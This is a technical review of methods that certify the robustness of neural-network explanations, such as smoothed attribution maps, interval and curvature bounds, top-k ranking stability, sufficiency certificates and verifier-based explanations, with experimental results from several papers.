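Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, four of them convolutional networks and one a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used 100 photographs that two of the networks had classified with high confidence. The default settings were σ = 0.15, τ = 0.75 and 100 noisy copies, which gave a radius of 0.10 with 99.9% confidence. They ran each method on the input pixels and on the network's last spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse map from that layer to the size of the image.

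They measured the share of pixels certified with either mark, and then tested whether the certified important pixels were in the right place. For this test, they joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and explained the class of one of them. The score is the share of certified important pixels that fall in that photograph, so a random map would score about 25%.

RISE and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) did best overall. RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and credits the pixels that were visible when the network's output was high. LRP distributes the output backward through the layers according to fixed rules.

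| Method | Where applied | Pixels certified | Important pixels in the right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | input | most of all methods | nearly all at K = 10% |
| LRP | input | second most | nearly all at K = 10% |
| Plain gradient | input | almost none | many |
| Grad-CAM and its relatives | input | few | fewer than chance |
| CAM and Grad-CAM | last layer | more than at the input | nearly all at K = 10% |
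| Plain gradient | last layer | among the most | about chance |

Either measure can mislead on its own. At the input, plain gradients had the best location score of the five methods that work backward from the output, but that score counts only certified pixels, and plain gradients had hardly any. Certification can also improve a location score by discarding misplaced pixels whose marks were unstable. In the convolutional networks, plain gradients at the last layer gave nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image. Such a map explains nothing, but many of its pixels are certified because it is extremely stable.

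Another weakness of the share of certified pixels is that it counts pixels certified as unimportant as well as those certified as important. When K is small, most certified pixels are unimportant ones, so a high share may be weak evidence about the part of the map that people look at. Integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input had almost no certified pixels of either kind at the input. This is unfortunate because integrated gradients are among the methods with the best theoretical justification.

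Anani and colleagues also tested faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network. They deleted the certified important pixels in steps, starting with those that stayed certified at the smallest K, and recorded the network's confidence in the original label. At the input, confidence fell fastest for RISE and LRP. At the last layer, the first deletion step changed the prediction for most methods, and even for the uninformative grid patterns. The grid patterns probably had this effect because deleting pixels in a grid produces images unlike those the network was trained on. So this test can't separate good maps from bad ones at the last layer.

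RISE also performed well on the vision transformer, where Grad-CAM and its relatives did poorly. The team didn't test LRP on that model because it was hard to adapt. The results come from 100 easily classified photographs. Noise changes the prediction more often on harder images, so they could well have fewer certificates.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, applies the vote to a different kind of explanation called a circuit, a small part of a network that is responsible for a particular behavior. Researchers find circuits by running the network on example inputs. The method randomly deletes examples, searches for the circuit again each time, and certifies each component as in or out, or abstains. If it deletes each example with probability 0.9 and requires a 95% majority, the certified decisions hold under any five insertions, deletions or replacements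 in the set of examples. The certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate and had up to 80% fewer components than uncertified ones. The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not changes to the input being explained.

### Which map and which label the proof covers

As with labels, all these certificates cover only the smoothed explanation, not the original. A developer who wants the guarantee must therefore show users the smoothed version, which describes how the model behaves on noisy versions of the image that it would never receive in normal use.

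Levine and colleagues compare the map averaged over the copies drawn for the given image with the ideal map, averaged over infinitely many copies, of any image within the radius. So if the given image has already been tampered with, its map still overlaps with the ideal map of the clean image, as long as the change was within the radius.

Noise can change the predicted label, so it matters which label the method explains. Levine and colleagues use the gradient of the largest class score. If the network classifies 80 noisy copies as a dog and 20 as a cat, the smoothed map mixes 80 explanations of "dog" with 20 of "cat". Liu and colleagues instead pass the label to the attribution method as a fixed input, so every explanation is for "dog", even when the network classifies the copy as a cat. Anani and colleagues don't specify a rule for copies whose predicted labels differ. Their theorem is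 valid for either choice, but the resulting maps explain different things.

The choice of which label to explain also determines what the certificate covers when an attack changes the predicted label. If the method always explains the top label, the certificate still applies, so the map must stay nearly the same even though the prediction has changed, which can hide the change from the user. If the method explains a fixed label, such as "dog", the certificate covers only the map for that label. A user who sees the new prediction "cat" and asks for its explanation gets a map with no proven guarantee.

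A developer could avoid this by certifying the label as well. In the earlier example with σ = 0.25, a label with 90% of the votes was safe up to a distance of 0.32. Pixel marks certified with the same noise and τ = 0.75 are safe up to 0.17. Within 0.17, both guarantees hold if the developer also uses the smoothed classifier for the prediction.

### What the sampling costs

Liu and colleagues use 50 noisy copies in their main experiments, Anani and colleagues use 100, Levine and colleagues use 8,192, and Wang and Kong use 100,000. Each copy needs its own explanation, which can itself take a lot of computation. RISE, the most certifiable method at the input, is also one of the slowest. It covers the image in 6,000 different ways to produce one map, so a certificate with 100 copies takes 600,000 runs of the classifier.

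Using fewer copies limits what one can certify. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, no method had any certified pixels left, because 100 copies were too few. Even if all 100 copies agree on a pixel, a mark with a true probability of only 0.95 would produce that result 0.6% of the time, which is more than the 0.1% error they allowed. Certifying a pixel at this τ would take at least 135 unanimous copies, and more if the error limit has to cover all pixels together.

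Wang and Kong report about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. That is surprisingly fast, since Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for 100,000 classifications, which require no gradients. Liu and colleagues warn that computing a single map for large images or networks can take hours with the settings of earlier certified methods.

Two recent proposals reduce the computation needed to certify labels. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. It instead trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrates these predictions on a sample of inputs so that the radii are correct with high probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the full certificate with a substitute that takes less computation, and limits how often, on average over inputs, the substitute wrongly approves an input.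 The same ideas might work for explanations, but the guarantee would be weaker. A low error rate over typical images offers little protection if the attacker can choose an image on which the substitute is wrong.

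## What can be proved about an explanation's stability from the model itself?

Smoothing does not certify the original model's explanation. The alternative is to use the model's weights to prove a limit on how far that explanation can move when the input changes. The attacker can choose from infinitely many inputs, so the proof has to use ranges or rates of change that cover all of them. These ranges and rates usually overstate what the attacker can do.

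Interval methods compute a bound that holds for a given network and input without further assumptions, but so far they work only for small networks. One curvature bound gives numbers for larger networks, but it is valid only if the explanation changes at a constant rate. Most of the other results below explain why some models have steadier explanations than others, but don't give a useful guarantee for any particular image.

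### Following ranges through the network

Suppose a model is a single neuron that outputs f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and the explanation is its gradient. At the input (1, 0.5), the sum 2x₁ − x₂ is 1.5. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, the sum ranges from 1.2 to 1.8. It stays positive, so the gradient is (2, −1) for every input the attacker can choose, and the explanation can't change.

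If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.6, the sum ranges from −0.3 to 3.3. The neuron has a slope of 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative. Multiplying this range of slopes by the weights gives a first score between 0 and 2 and a second score between −1 and 0. These ranges contain every possible gradient, but also impossible ones such as (2, 0), because the two scores change together. In a deep network, this overestimate grows from layer to layer.

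In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) apply the same calculation to whole networks. A forward pass gives a range for every neuron, and a backward pass then gives a range for every feature's gradient. This takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes, while smoothing needs a separate explanation for each noisy copy. To rule out an attack that aims for a particular map, they find the map within the ranges that is closest to the target. If that map is still too far from the target, no attack within the limit can succeed. To certify that the explanation stays near the original, they instead check the map within the ranges that is farthest from the original.

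For ordinary networks, the ranges are too wide to prove anything useful. Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the ranges to the training loss. A width of zero would mean the gradient is the same for every input within the limit, so the network would be linear there. This training pushes networks toward being linear, which can make them less accurate.

They tested this on tables of financial data, handwritten digits and medical images of 28 by 28 pixels. The networks had two or three hidden layers, and the largest had just over half a million parameters. On the medical images, the attacker could change every value by up to 0.025, or about 6 brightness levels. That is close to the 8 levels in Noppel's experiments and far more than the fraction of a level that smoothing certifies when the change affects a whole image.

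The attacker's targets were 20 maps, each with a small square near a corner. Only the networks trained with the width penalty had a substantial share of cases certified. Their accuracy was 5% lower than that of ordinary networks on images of skin conditions and 3% lower on chest X-rays. In the case with the largest accuracy loss, accuracy fell by 20% while the certified share rose from 0% to 73%. For some digit classifiers, Wicker and colleagues certified that no image at all could produce any of the 20 target maps, but this does not rule out other misleading maps.

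On the chest X-rays, the average width of the ranges was 10.2 for an ordinary network and 0.026 for one trained only to have certifiable predictions. This fits Noppel's finding that training on labels alone can protect explanations. But the ranges also become narrower if all the gradients shrink, even if the pattern of the map is no steadier. With the width penalty, the ranges were about a hundred times narrower still.

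The method can't handle pooling or batch normalization, which are standard in many image networks. For large networks such as VGG16, the ranges become too wide to certify anything.

Computing a class activation map takes only a forward pass, because the map is a weighted sum of a late layer's feature maps. In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel of the map can take. The top 15 pixels are certain to remain the top 15 if the lowest possible value of each is at least as large as the highest possible value of any pixel outside the group. The team presented this work at a workshop in 2020, before Wicker and colleagues described their own method as the first formal certification of explanations for general networks.

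Gu and colleagues tested a network with four convolutional layers on traffic signs. For one "no entry" sign, they certified the explanation map against changes of up to 0.0009 per input value, less than a quarter of a brightness level. An attack of 0.07, or about 18 levels, left only 3 of the original top 15 pixels in the top 15. Over 200 signs, the smallest successful attack was typically about five times the certified limit, so the true limit is somewhere between the two. Each certificate took about a minute to compute. It covers the map for the originally predicted label, not the label itself, but they could almost always certify the label against larger changes.

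### Attention weights in language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) applies a refined version of this approach to language models. It certifies attention weights, which people often use as explanations, although they are not feature attributions. For each word, a component called an attention head assigns weights to the words in the text, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each. The certificate guarantees that the word with the largest weight stays the same.

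The method is more precise because it uses the fact that a head's weights always add up to 1. Suppose the possible ranges for three words are 0.45 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.15 to 0.4. The first word has at least 0.45 and the third at least 0.15, which leaves at most 0.4 for the second, so the second cannot overtake the first. The ranges alone would not rule this out, because they allow 0.5 for the second word and 0.45 for the first.

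Zhang and colleagues tested two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified both heads as detectors of repeated words. At the smallest perturbation, one head's certificate held for all 60 test sentences, and the other's held for only one sentence. The second head was already less reliable without any perturbation, picking out the repeated word in only 36 of the 60 sentences.

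The perturbations are tiny changes to the numbers that represent the words inside the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the size needed for the closest possible word swap, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who replaces even one word. In later layers, the certificate also depends on an error that they estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor. This estimate is not a proven limit, although they found no counterexample in 450 tests.

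### Why curvature limits the change

A single number can also limit how fast the gradient changes. With one feature, that number is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. If it is 4 and the attacker moves x by 0.1, the gradient changes by at most 0.4.

With many features, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient's score for feature i changes when feature j changes. Let H* be an upper limit on the size of this matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, add up the changes along a path from x to the attacked input x′. For a straight path, this gives

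‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ H* · ‖x′ − x‖.

They also proved a limit on H* for fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. It multiplies the sizes of the layers' weights together, many of them squared, so it grows very quickly with depth. For a network with five layers, each with weights of size 10 (again the root of the sum of squares), and activation functions whose first and second derivatives are at most 1, the limit is about 11 billion. The theorem then guarantees only that a change of length 0.01 moves the gradient by at most 110 million, which is useless as a certificate.

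But halving all the weights makes the limit about 900 times smaller. This is why explanations become steadier with weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small. The theorem is also a reason to prefer smooth activation functions to the usual ReLU, max(0, z), whose slope jumps at zero. On CIFAR-10, networks that combined weight decay, smooth activations and a penalty on the Hessian had much steadier explanations. However, the main experiments used random noise, which is a weaker test than an attack.

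### Training methods that came before the proofs

*Robust Attribution Regularization* and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* had already trained networks for stable explanations. The first of these, *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), uses integrated gradients to explain the training loss, with the clean input x as the baseline. The scores then show how much each feature contributed to the rise in loss between x and an attacked input x′. As *FAR* (2020) writes it, the training minimizes

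loss(x) + λ · max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

where IG(x, x′) is the list of scores, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the maximum is over all x′ within the attacker's limit.

Without the absolute values, the scores add up to loss(x′) − loss(x), by completeness. With λ = 1, the whole expression then becomes the largest loss(x′), which is what ordinary adversarial training minimizes. Training against attacks on labels therefore already controls the sum of the scores. The absolute values also keep positive and negative scores from cancelling out, which would let the explanation change while the loss stays the same.

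*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) penalizes curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues describe its penalty as applying to the largest curvature in any direction, while their own Hessian penalty covers roughly all directions. Anani and colleagues note that such training can improve robustness in tests but does not guarantee it.

Penalties on curvature also make training about four times slower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, May 2026) reports that a larger learning rate, meaning larger training steps, makes gradient explanations steadier with almost no extra computation. Larger steps tend to lead to solutions where the loss curves less sharply as the network's parameters change. Under several idealized assumptions, the paper proves that curvature with respect to the input then falls too. The proof concerns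 expected curvature after training, so it explains the trend but does not certify any individual explanation.

The benefit often doesn't carry over to attention weights. The more a head can concentrate its weight on a few words, the further an attacker can shift that weight. Larger learning rates allow more concentration. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by removing the requirement that the weights add up to 1, but they present this as a test of their explanation for the failure, not as a finished solution.

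### A computable bound that needs an assumption

The weight-based limit on curvature is enormous because it has to hold for every possible input. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, measure how fast the explanation changes at the given input, and assume that this rate stays constant within the attacker's limit. For an explanation g and a change of length at most ε,

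‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ξε,

where ξ is the largest singular value of the matrix of g's derivatives. This is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any change δ. If ξ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the explanation moves by at most 0.3.

One can compute this bound for a network such as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which is much larger than the networks in the interval experiments. But the bound doesn't work for the gradients of a ReLU network, which are constant within each region of inputs and jump at the borders between regions. So ξ is zero almost everywhere even though the explanation can change suddenly. Wang and Kong therefore replace ReLU with a smooth function, and the bound applies to that version of the network.

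The assumption also fails in some of Wang and Kong's own tests. For two of the models trained to resist attacks, 6.2% of the attacked explanations on handwritten digits or images of clothing moved further than the bound allows. On CIFAR-10, the share was at most 0.42%. These tests used an attack on the label, so an attack designed to change the explanation might well have broken the bound more often. Wang and Kong correct the bound by measuring the change in the direction that should be worst and enlarging the bound if necessary. The corrected bound covered every attacked explanation, but it relies on a measurement at one point and isn't proved for the others.

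In the same CIFAR-10 tests, one of the most robust models had an average change of 0.024 and an average bound of 0.169. Some of that gap is expected because an average attack is weaker than the worst one. The 2023 paper uses the correct formula to convert distances into angles, unlike Wang and Kong's 2024 paper on uniform smoothing.

Wang and Kong also tested whether the bound becomes smaller if the attacker has to keep the predicted label. With two labels and an explanation that changes at a constant rate, it does not, even though the attacker has fewer options. A change δ to the input and its opposite −δ then move the explanation equally far. If the worst change δ would tip the prediction to the runner-up label, the attacker can use −δ instead, which moves the input away from that boundary. They consider only the runner-up. With more labels, −δ could lead to a third one, in which case the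 bound would still be valid but the attacker might not be able to reach it.

### Keeping the top features on top

Two maps can be a small distance apart and still differ in the features that people look at. Suppose four features have scores of 0.90, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.10, and the user sees the top two. Raising the first score to 1.40 moves the map by a distance of 0.5 without changing the top two. Lowering the second score to 0.46 and raising the third to 0.49 moves the map by less than 0.06 but replaces one of the top two. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect on an image. Of two attacked maps, the one closer to the original shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels with it, while the more distant one shared 92%.

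They instead measure the gap between two scores, h = Iᵢ − Iⱼ, where feature i is in the top k and feature j is not. The *thickness* of this pair is the average gap along the straight line from x to a nearby input x′, averaged again over many choices of x′. The thickness of the whole explanation is the average over all such pairs. An earlier version of the work, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), defined thickness as the probability that feature i stays ahead of feature j along the line. They switched to the average gap because that probability is hard to optimize.

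A large average gap doesn't rule out that some input reverses the order, so thickness is not a certificate. But the paper also proves one. The order of every pair stays the same for all changes of length up to

min over pairs of h / max ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖,

where Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the rows of the Hessian for the two features, and the maximum is over all inputs within reach of the attacker. If the smallest gap is 0.2 and no gap can shrink by more than 4 per unit of distance, the order is safe up to 0.05. For smoothed maps, the noise level sets the limit on this rate, whereas here one has to find the largest rate over a whole neighborhood of the input, which is hard for a real network.

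Chen and colleagues do not compute this certificate in their experiments. Their training method, R2ET, rewards large gaps and penalizes the Hessian at the training inputs, which needs only two extra backward passes per step. The table gives the percentage of top features that stayed at the top after an attack on the ranking. It counts the top 8 features for the first three datasets, which are tabular and have 16 to 28 features, and the top 50 for the others, including ADHD, a dataset of brain networks.

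| Training method | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Smooth activations | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Largest-curvature penalty (2020) | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | – | – | – |
| Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
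| R2ET without the Hessian penalty | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 |

R2ET made the largest difference on ADHD. On the two image datasets, the Hessian penalty alone did about as well as R2ET, and on COMPAS, smooth activations did best. The largest-curvature penalty from *Smoothed Geometry* helped on only one of the three tabular datasets. The high percentages for tabular datasets are less impressive because two random selections of 8 of COMPAS's 16 features would overlap by 50% on average.

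The share of top features that stayed in place depended heavily on the kind of attack. For the ordinary ADHD network, it was 81.1% under an attack that maximized the distance between the maps, compared with 45.5% under the attack on the ranking.

Thickness also predicted how hard individual explanations were to attack. For an R2ET model on COMPAS, its correlation with the number of steps an attacker needed to push the first feature out of the top 8 was 0.89, compared with only 0.06 for the size of the Hessian. This supports Chen and colleagues' argument that low curvature alone isn't enough to make an explanation stable if the scores are close together, although the comparison covers just one model and one dataset.

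### Explanations that remove features

Shapley values, LIME and RISE rely on removing features instead of on gradients. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved a bound for several methods of this kind:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖.

Here φ(x) is the list of scores, g depends on how the method removes features, and h depends on how it summarizes their effects.

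Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance. The factor g equals L if the method replaces removed features with fixed baseline values, or with values drawn from the data regardless of the remaining features. The method can also draw replacements that fit the remaining features, such as a weight that is plausible for a patient's height. Changing the height then also changes the replacements, so the factor grows to g = L + 2BM, where B is the largest size of the model's output and M limits how fast the distribution of replacements can change.

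The second factor is h = 2√d for d features if the summary is the Shapley value. A Shapley value averages differences between two outputs, one with the feature and one without it. If the input moves by a distance r, each output changes by at most Lr, so each score changes by at most 2Lr. The list of d scores therefore moves by at most 2√d · Lr. The same factor applies to Banzhaf values, which give every combination of features equal weight, and to leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time. RISE averages only the outputs with the feature present, so its factor is √d.

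This bound for removal-based explanations depends on how fast the model's output changes, whereas the curvature bounds depend on how fast its gradient changes. A ReLU network's gradient can jump but its output can't, so removal-based explanations are better protected in this respect. A guarantee on how fast the predictions change therefore also limits how fast these explanations change.

For real networks, however, the numbers are usually too large to be useful. The factor 2√d is 448 if every pixel of a 224 by 224 image counts as a feature, and 28 if each feature is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. L also takes a lot of computation to determine for a large network, and simple upper bounds on it are loose.

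Lin and colleagues therefore checked the bound on a logistic regression with four features, for which they could calculate L exactly. They moved 50 test inputs in random directions by up to 2. The largest changes in the Shapley values stayed below the bound and grew in proportion to L, as the theorem predicts. When two features were identical, the bound for replacements that fit the remaining features became infinite, but the measured changes stayed moderate.

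For neural networks, they tested only the trend. Weight decay tends to lower L, so it should make the explanations steadier. It did on data about wine quality, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, though strong weight decay made the ImageNet classifier less accurate. A model with a flatter output also has smaller scores, which alone could have explained the smaller differences. But on the wine and digit data, the trend also appeared in correlations between the explanations, which don't depend on the overall size of the scores. All these tests used random changes, so they don't show how stable the explanations would be under attack.

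The choice of summary also affects robustness when the limit is on the combined change in all 2^d outputs instead of the largest change in any one of them. Banzhaf values are then the most robust in a broad class of summaries, and Shapley values are the most robust in a class that satisfies completeness, which Banzhaf values do not. With ten features, an error in the outputs can affect Shapley values about seven times as much as Banzhaf values. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative and suggest that considering only inputs near x and a specific limit on the attacker may give tighter ones.

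## Can one certify that the highlighted features are enough to fix the prediction?

Researchers treat an explanation as a set of highlighted features, such as the top 25%, and try to prove that the set is *sufficient*, meaning that the label stays the same as long as those features are unchanged, whatever happens to the rest. A limit on how far the scores can move does not show whether the high-scoring features determine the prediction in this way.

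Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, give an example of an explanation that fails this test. A vision transformer classified a photograph as a goldfish with 98.7% confidence. Given only the quarter of the photograph that SHAP scored highest, it still predicted "goldfish", with 95.9% confidence. Revealing one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl".

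### Revealing more of the input

Xue and colleagues call an explanation *stable* if revealing any other features leaves the label unchanged. This is a property of the prediction, whereas the stability certificates in earlier sections concern the scores.

There are too many cases to check one by one. Their images have 64 patches, so if an explanation highlights 16, there are 2^48, or about 281 trillion, ways to reveal some of the other 48. They therefore define two weaker properties. An explanation is *incrementally stable* with radius r if, starting from the explanation alone, revealing up to r more features never changes the label. It is *decrementally stable* with radius r if, starting from the whole image, hiding up to r features outside the explanation never changes the label. If both radii reached 24 patches and the explanation alone got the same label as the whole image, the explanation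 would be fully stable.

To certify a radius, they smooth the classifier by randomly dropping features, much as the random subspace method does. Each copy keeps every feature with probability λ, and the smoothed classifier averages the original classifier's outputs instead of taking a vote. Suppose someone reveals m more features. A copy changes only if it keeps at least one of them, which has a probability of at most mλ. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the average for any label changes by at most mλ. The leading label can lose that much and the runner-up can gain that much, so the label is safe while m is below

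r = (g_A − g_B)/(2λ),

where g_A and g_B are the smoothed scores of the two leading labels. With λ = 1/8 and scores of 0.75 and 0.15, r is 2.4, so one can reveal any two patches.

Adding Gaussian noise to the mask would not work because it would reveal some of the hidden features. If features were dropped independently, computing an exact average would require all 2^64 masks. Xue and colleagues instead link the random choices so that only 64 different masks can occur, while each feature still appears in exactly a share λ of them. The average then takes 64 runs of the classifier and has no sampling error.

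The gap between two scores can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ), which is four patches when λ = 1/8. A radius of 24 would require λ to be at most 1/48. The classifier would then receive, on average, between one and two patches of the whole image, so this method can't realistically certify full stability.

The experiments tested the certificates on 2,000 inputs each for the vision transformer, the image network ResNet50 and the language model RoBERTa. Decremental radii were larger than incremental ones. At λ = 1/8, the classifier receives about eight patches when it starts from the whole image but only about two when it starts from the highlighted quarter, so it is less confident in the second case. In attack tests on 250 images, the label often stayed the same even when up to half of the patches were changed. The certificates are therefore probably very conservative, although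 a stronger attack might have changed the label with fewer patches. Accuracy fell as λ fell, most sharply for ResNet50.

Xue and colleagues state their guarantee only for revealing or hiding features. But an attacker who replaces up to r features with arbitrary values, where r is the same radius, can't change the smoothed label either, because replacing features doesn't affect the copies of the input that drop them, as in the random subspace method.

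### From every addition to most additions

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, call the incremental property *hard stability* and propose a weaker alternative, *soft stability*, which means certifying a value for the *stability rate*. The stability rate at radius r is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the label unchanged.

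The certificate needs only random samples. One draws N additions, runs the model on each and records the share that keep the label. With probability at least 1 − δ, this share is within ε of the true rate if

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, the right side is 2.996/0.02, so 150 samples are enough. This number does not depend on the size of the model or the number of features.

Unlike the hard guarantee, this certificate applies to the original model, with no smoothing or loss of accuracy, and gives informative values when many features are added. Jin and colleagues tested it on 2,000 ImageNet images and 10,653 tweets. On images, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher stability rates than those from gradient methods, and all of them did better than random selections. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart.

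But soft stability gives up protection against an attacker who chooses which additional features to reveal. Jin and colleagues use images with 196 patches, of which the explanation highlights 49. There are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three of the other 147. If all 150 sampled additions keep the label, the certificate still allows about 53,000 of the possible additions to change it, and an attacker needs only one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are "statistical rather than robustly adversarial".

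They also offer a version for hard stability, which needs only 22 samples at the same settings, but the label must stay unchanged in all of them. The name is misleading because the theorem shows only that at most 10% of additions change the label, not that none do.

The rate at radius 100 mainly describes additions of about 74 patches, because most sets of up to 100 patches out of 147 are about that size. The rate at this radius could be high even if the rate for adding a single patch is low.

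Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally improved stability with little loss of accuracy. Their theorem only partly explains this. It shows that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate, but it assumes that the model's distance from its decision boundary stays the same, and smoothing can shrink that distance. For example, if a model adds up contributions from the visible features and compares the sum with zero, smoothing multiplies every sum by λ, so no prediction changes and neither does the stability rate.

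### Where an explanation can be reused

Some explanations, such as LIME's linear models, are formulas that one can apply to other inputs. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest cube around the explained input in which the formula still approximates the model's output. In their main experiments, they allow an error of at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

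Their method only needs to query the model. It samples points in a cube, enlarges the cube if the formula is accurate enough at all of them, and shrinks it otherwise. The most elaborate version samples more densely around the points where the formula was least accurate. They tested it with ResNet50 on ImageNet, a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and tree models on two tabular datasets, using up to 10,000 queries per cube.

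The guarantee is again statistical. If violations fill 0.1% of a cube, 1,000 uniform samples miss all of them 37% of the time, while 10,000 almost never do. This share is unknown in practice, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the probability of error from the same samples. With thousands of features, the violations may lie in a few corners that random samples almost never reach but an attacker could target.

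A trust region also doesn't fix the label. If the formula gives 0.6 for "approve", the model's output could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85. The region doesn't guarantee that the explanation method would return the same explanation for a neighboring input either. On a credit dataset, new LIME explanations for inputs inside the region shared 85% of their top five features with the original, compared with 77% for inputs outside it.

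### Explanations from network verifiers

A verifier is a program that either proves that a network assigns the same label to every input in a given region or finds a counterexample. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses one to construct a sufficient set without an attribution method. The label is guaranteed to stay the same as long as the features in the set keep their values and each of the others changes by at most ε.

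The algorithm goes through the features one at a time. For each one, it uses the verifier to check whether the label would stay the same if that feature could vary along with all those already set free. If so, the feature is set free too; otherwise, it goes into the explanation.

The explanation can depend on the order in which the algorithm tests the features. Suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains "free" or "prize". For "free prize Tuesday", the algorithm can let "Tuesday" vary, and then either of the other two words, but not both. The explanation is "prize" if it tests "free" first, and "free" if it tests "prize" first. Both are minimal, meaning that no feature can be left out, but other inputs may have minimal explanations of different sizes. Wu and colleagues start with the features that affect the output least, which usually gives smaller explanations.

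On handwritten digits, with ε at 5% of the brightness range, the average explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels and took about three minutes to compute. On traffic signs, with ε at 0.5%, or about one brightness level, it contained 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes. Explanations of digits often included black background pixels, because turning those pixels white could have changed a 2 into a 0 or a 3.

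If the verifier's result for a feature is inconclusive, the feature stays in the explanation. The guarantee remains valid, but the explanation grows. With a faster, less precise verifier, Wu and colleagues computed explanations for a network with 106,416 ReLU neurons. Each took almost two and a half hours.

Later work has mainly reduced the computation. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes the successor to VeriX, which produces smaller explanations in less time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified network and refines it only where necessary, which cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets.

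De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) worked with a digit classifier of about 230,000 ReLUs in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The verifier ran out of time on so many pixels that the standard explanation of one digit covered much of the image. They therefore divided the features into three groups: those proved irrelevant, those for which the verifier found a change that flips the label, and those it could not decide. The second group was small and easy to interpret. However, the proof of sufficiency requires the undecided pixels to stay fixed too, so the second group alone is not guaranteed to be enough to fix the prediction.

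*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. It computes a limit on how much each feature could reduce the predicted label's lead over the other labels. If the lead is 2.0 and four features could reduce it by at most 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, the first three can be freed together because their total is 1.7. The method doesn't need to order the features, and it runs on graphics processors. The limits are cautious, so the explanation may contain features that an exact method would drop. *FAME* produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

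### Which attacker each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | Attacker covered | Strength of the guarantee | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stability | reveals any r hidden features | proof, for the smoothed model | vision transformer, ResNet50, RoBERTa |
| Soft stability | none who can choose; covers random additions | statistical | the same, without smoothing |
| Trust region | changes any features within the cube, unless sampling missed a violation | statistical | ResNet50 |
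| Verifier-based explanation | changes all features outside the explanation by up to ε | proof, for the original model | about 230,000 ReLUs; a ResNet on CIFAR-10 |

Only the verifier-based explanations in the table come with any guarantee against an attacker who alters the whole background of an input to an unsmoothed model. But the guarantee holds only if the attacker leaves the highlighted features alone, and real attackers have no reason to do so.

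### When the input has already been manipulated

Suppose an attacker has changed a clean input x into x′ and flipped the label, and the user computes a sufficient explanation for x′. The proof can correctly show that the highlighted features force the label even though the label is wrong. Wu and colleagues note that VeriX explains a prediction whether or not it is accurate. They also cite work that found regions around attacked inputs in which every point is provably misclassified. If ε is small enough that all allowed perturbations stay inside such a region, every feature is irrelevant and the VeriX explanation is empty.

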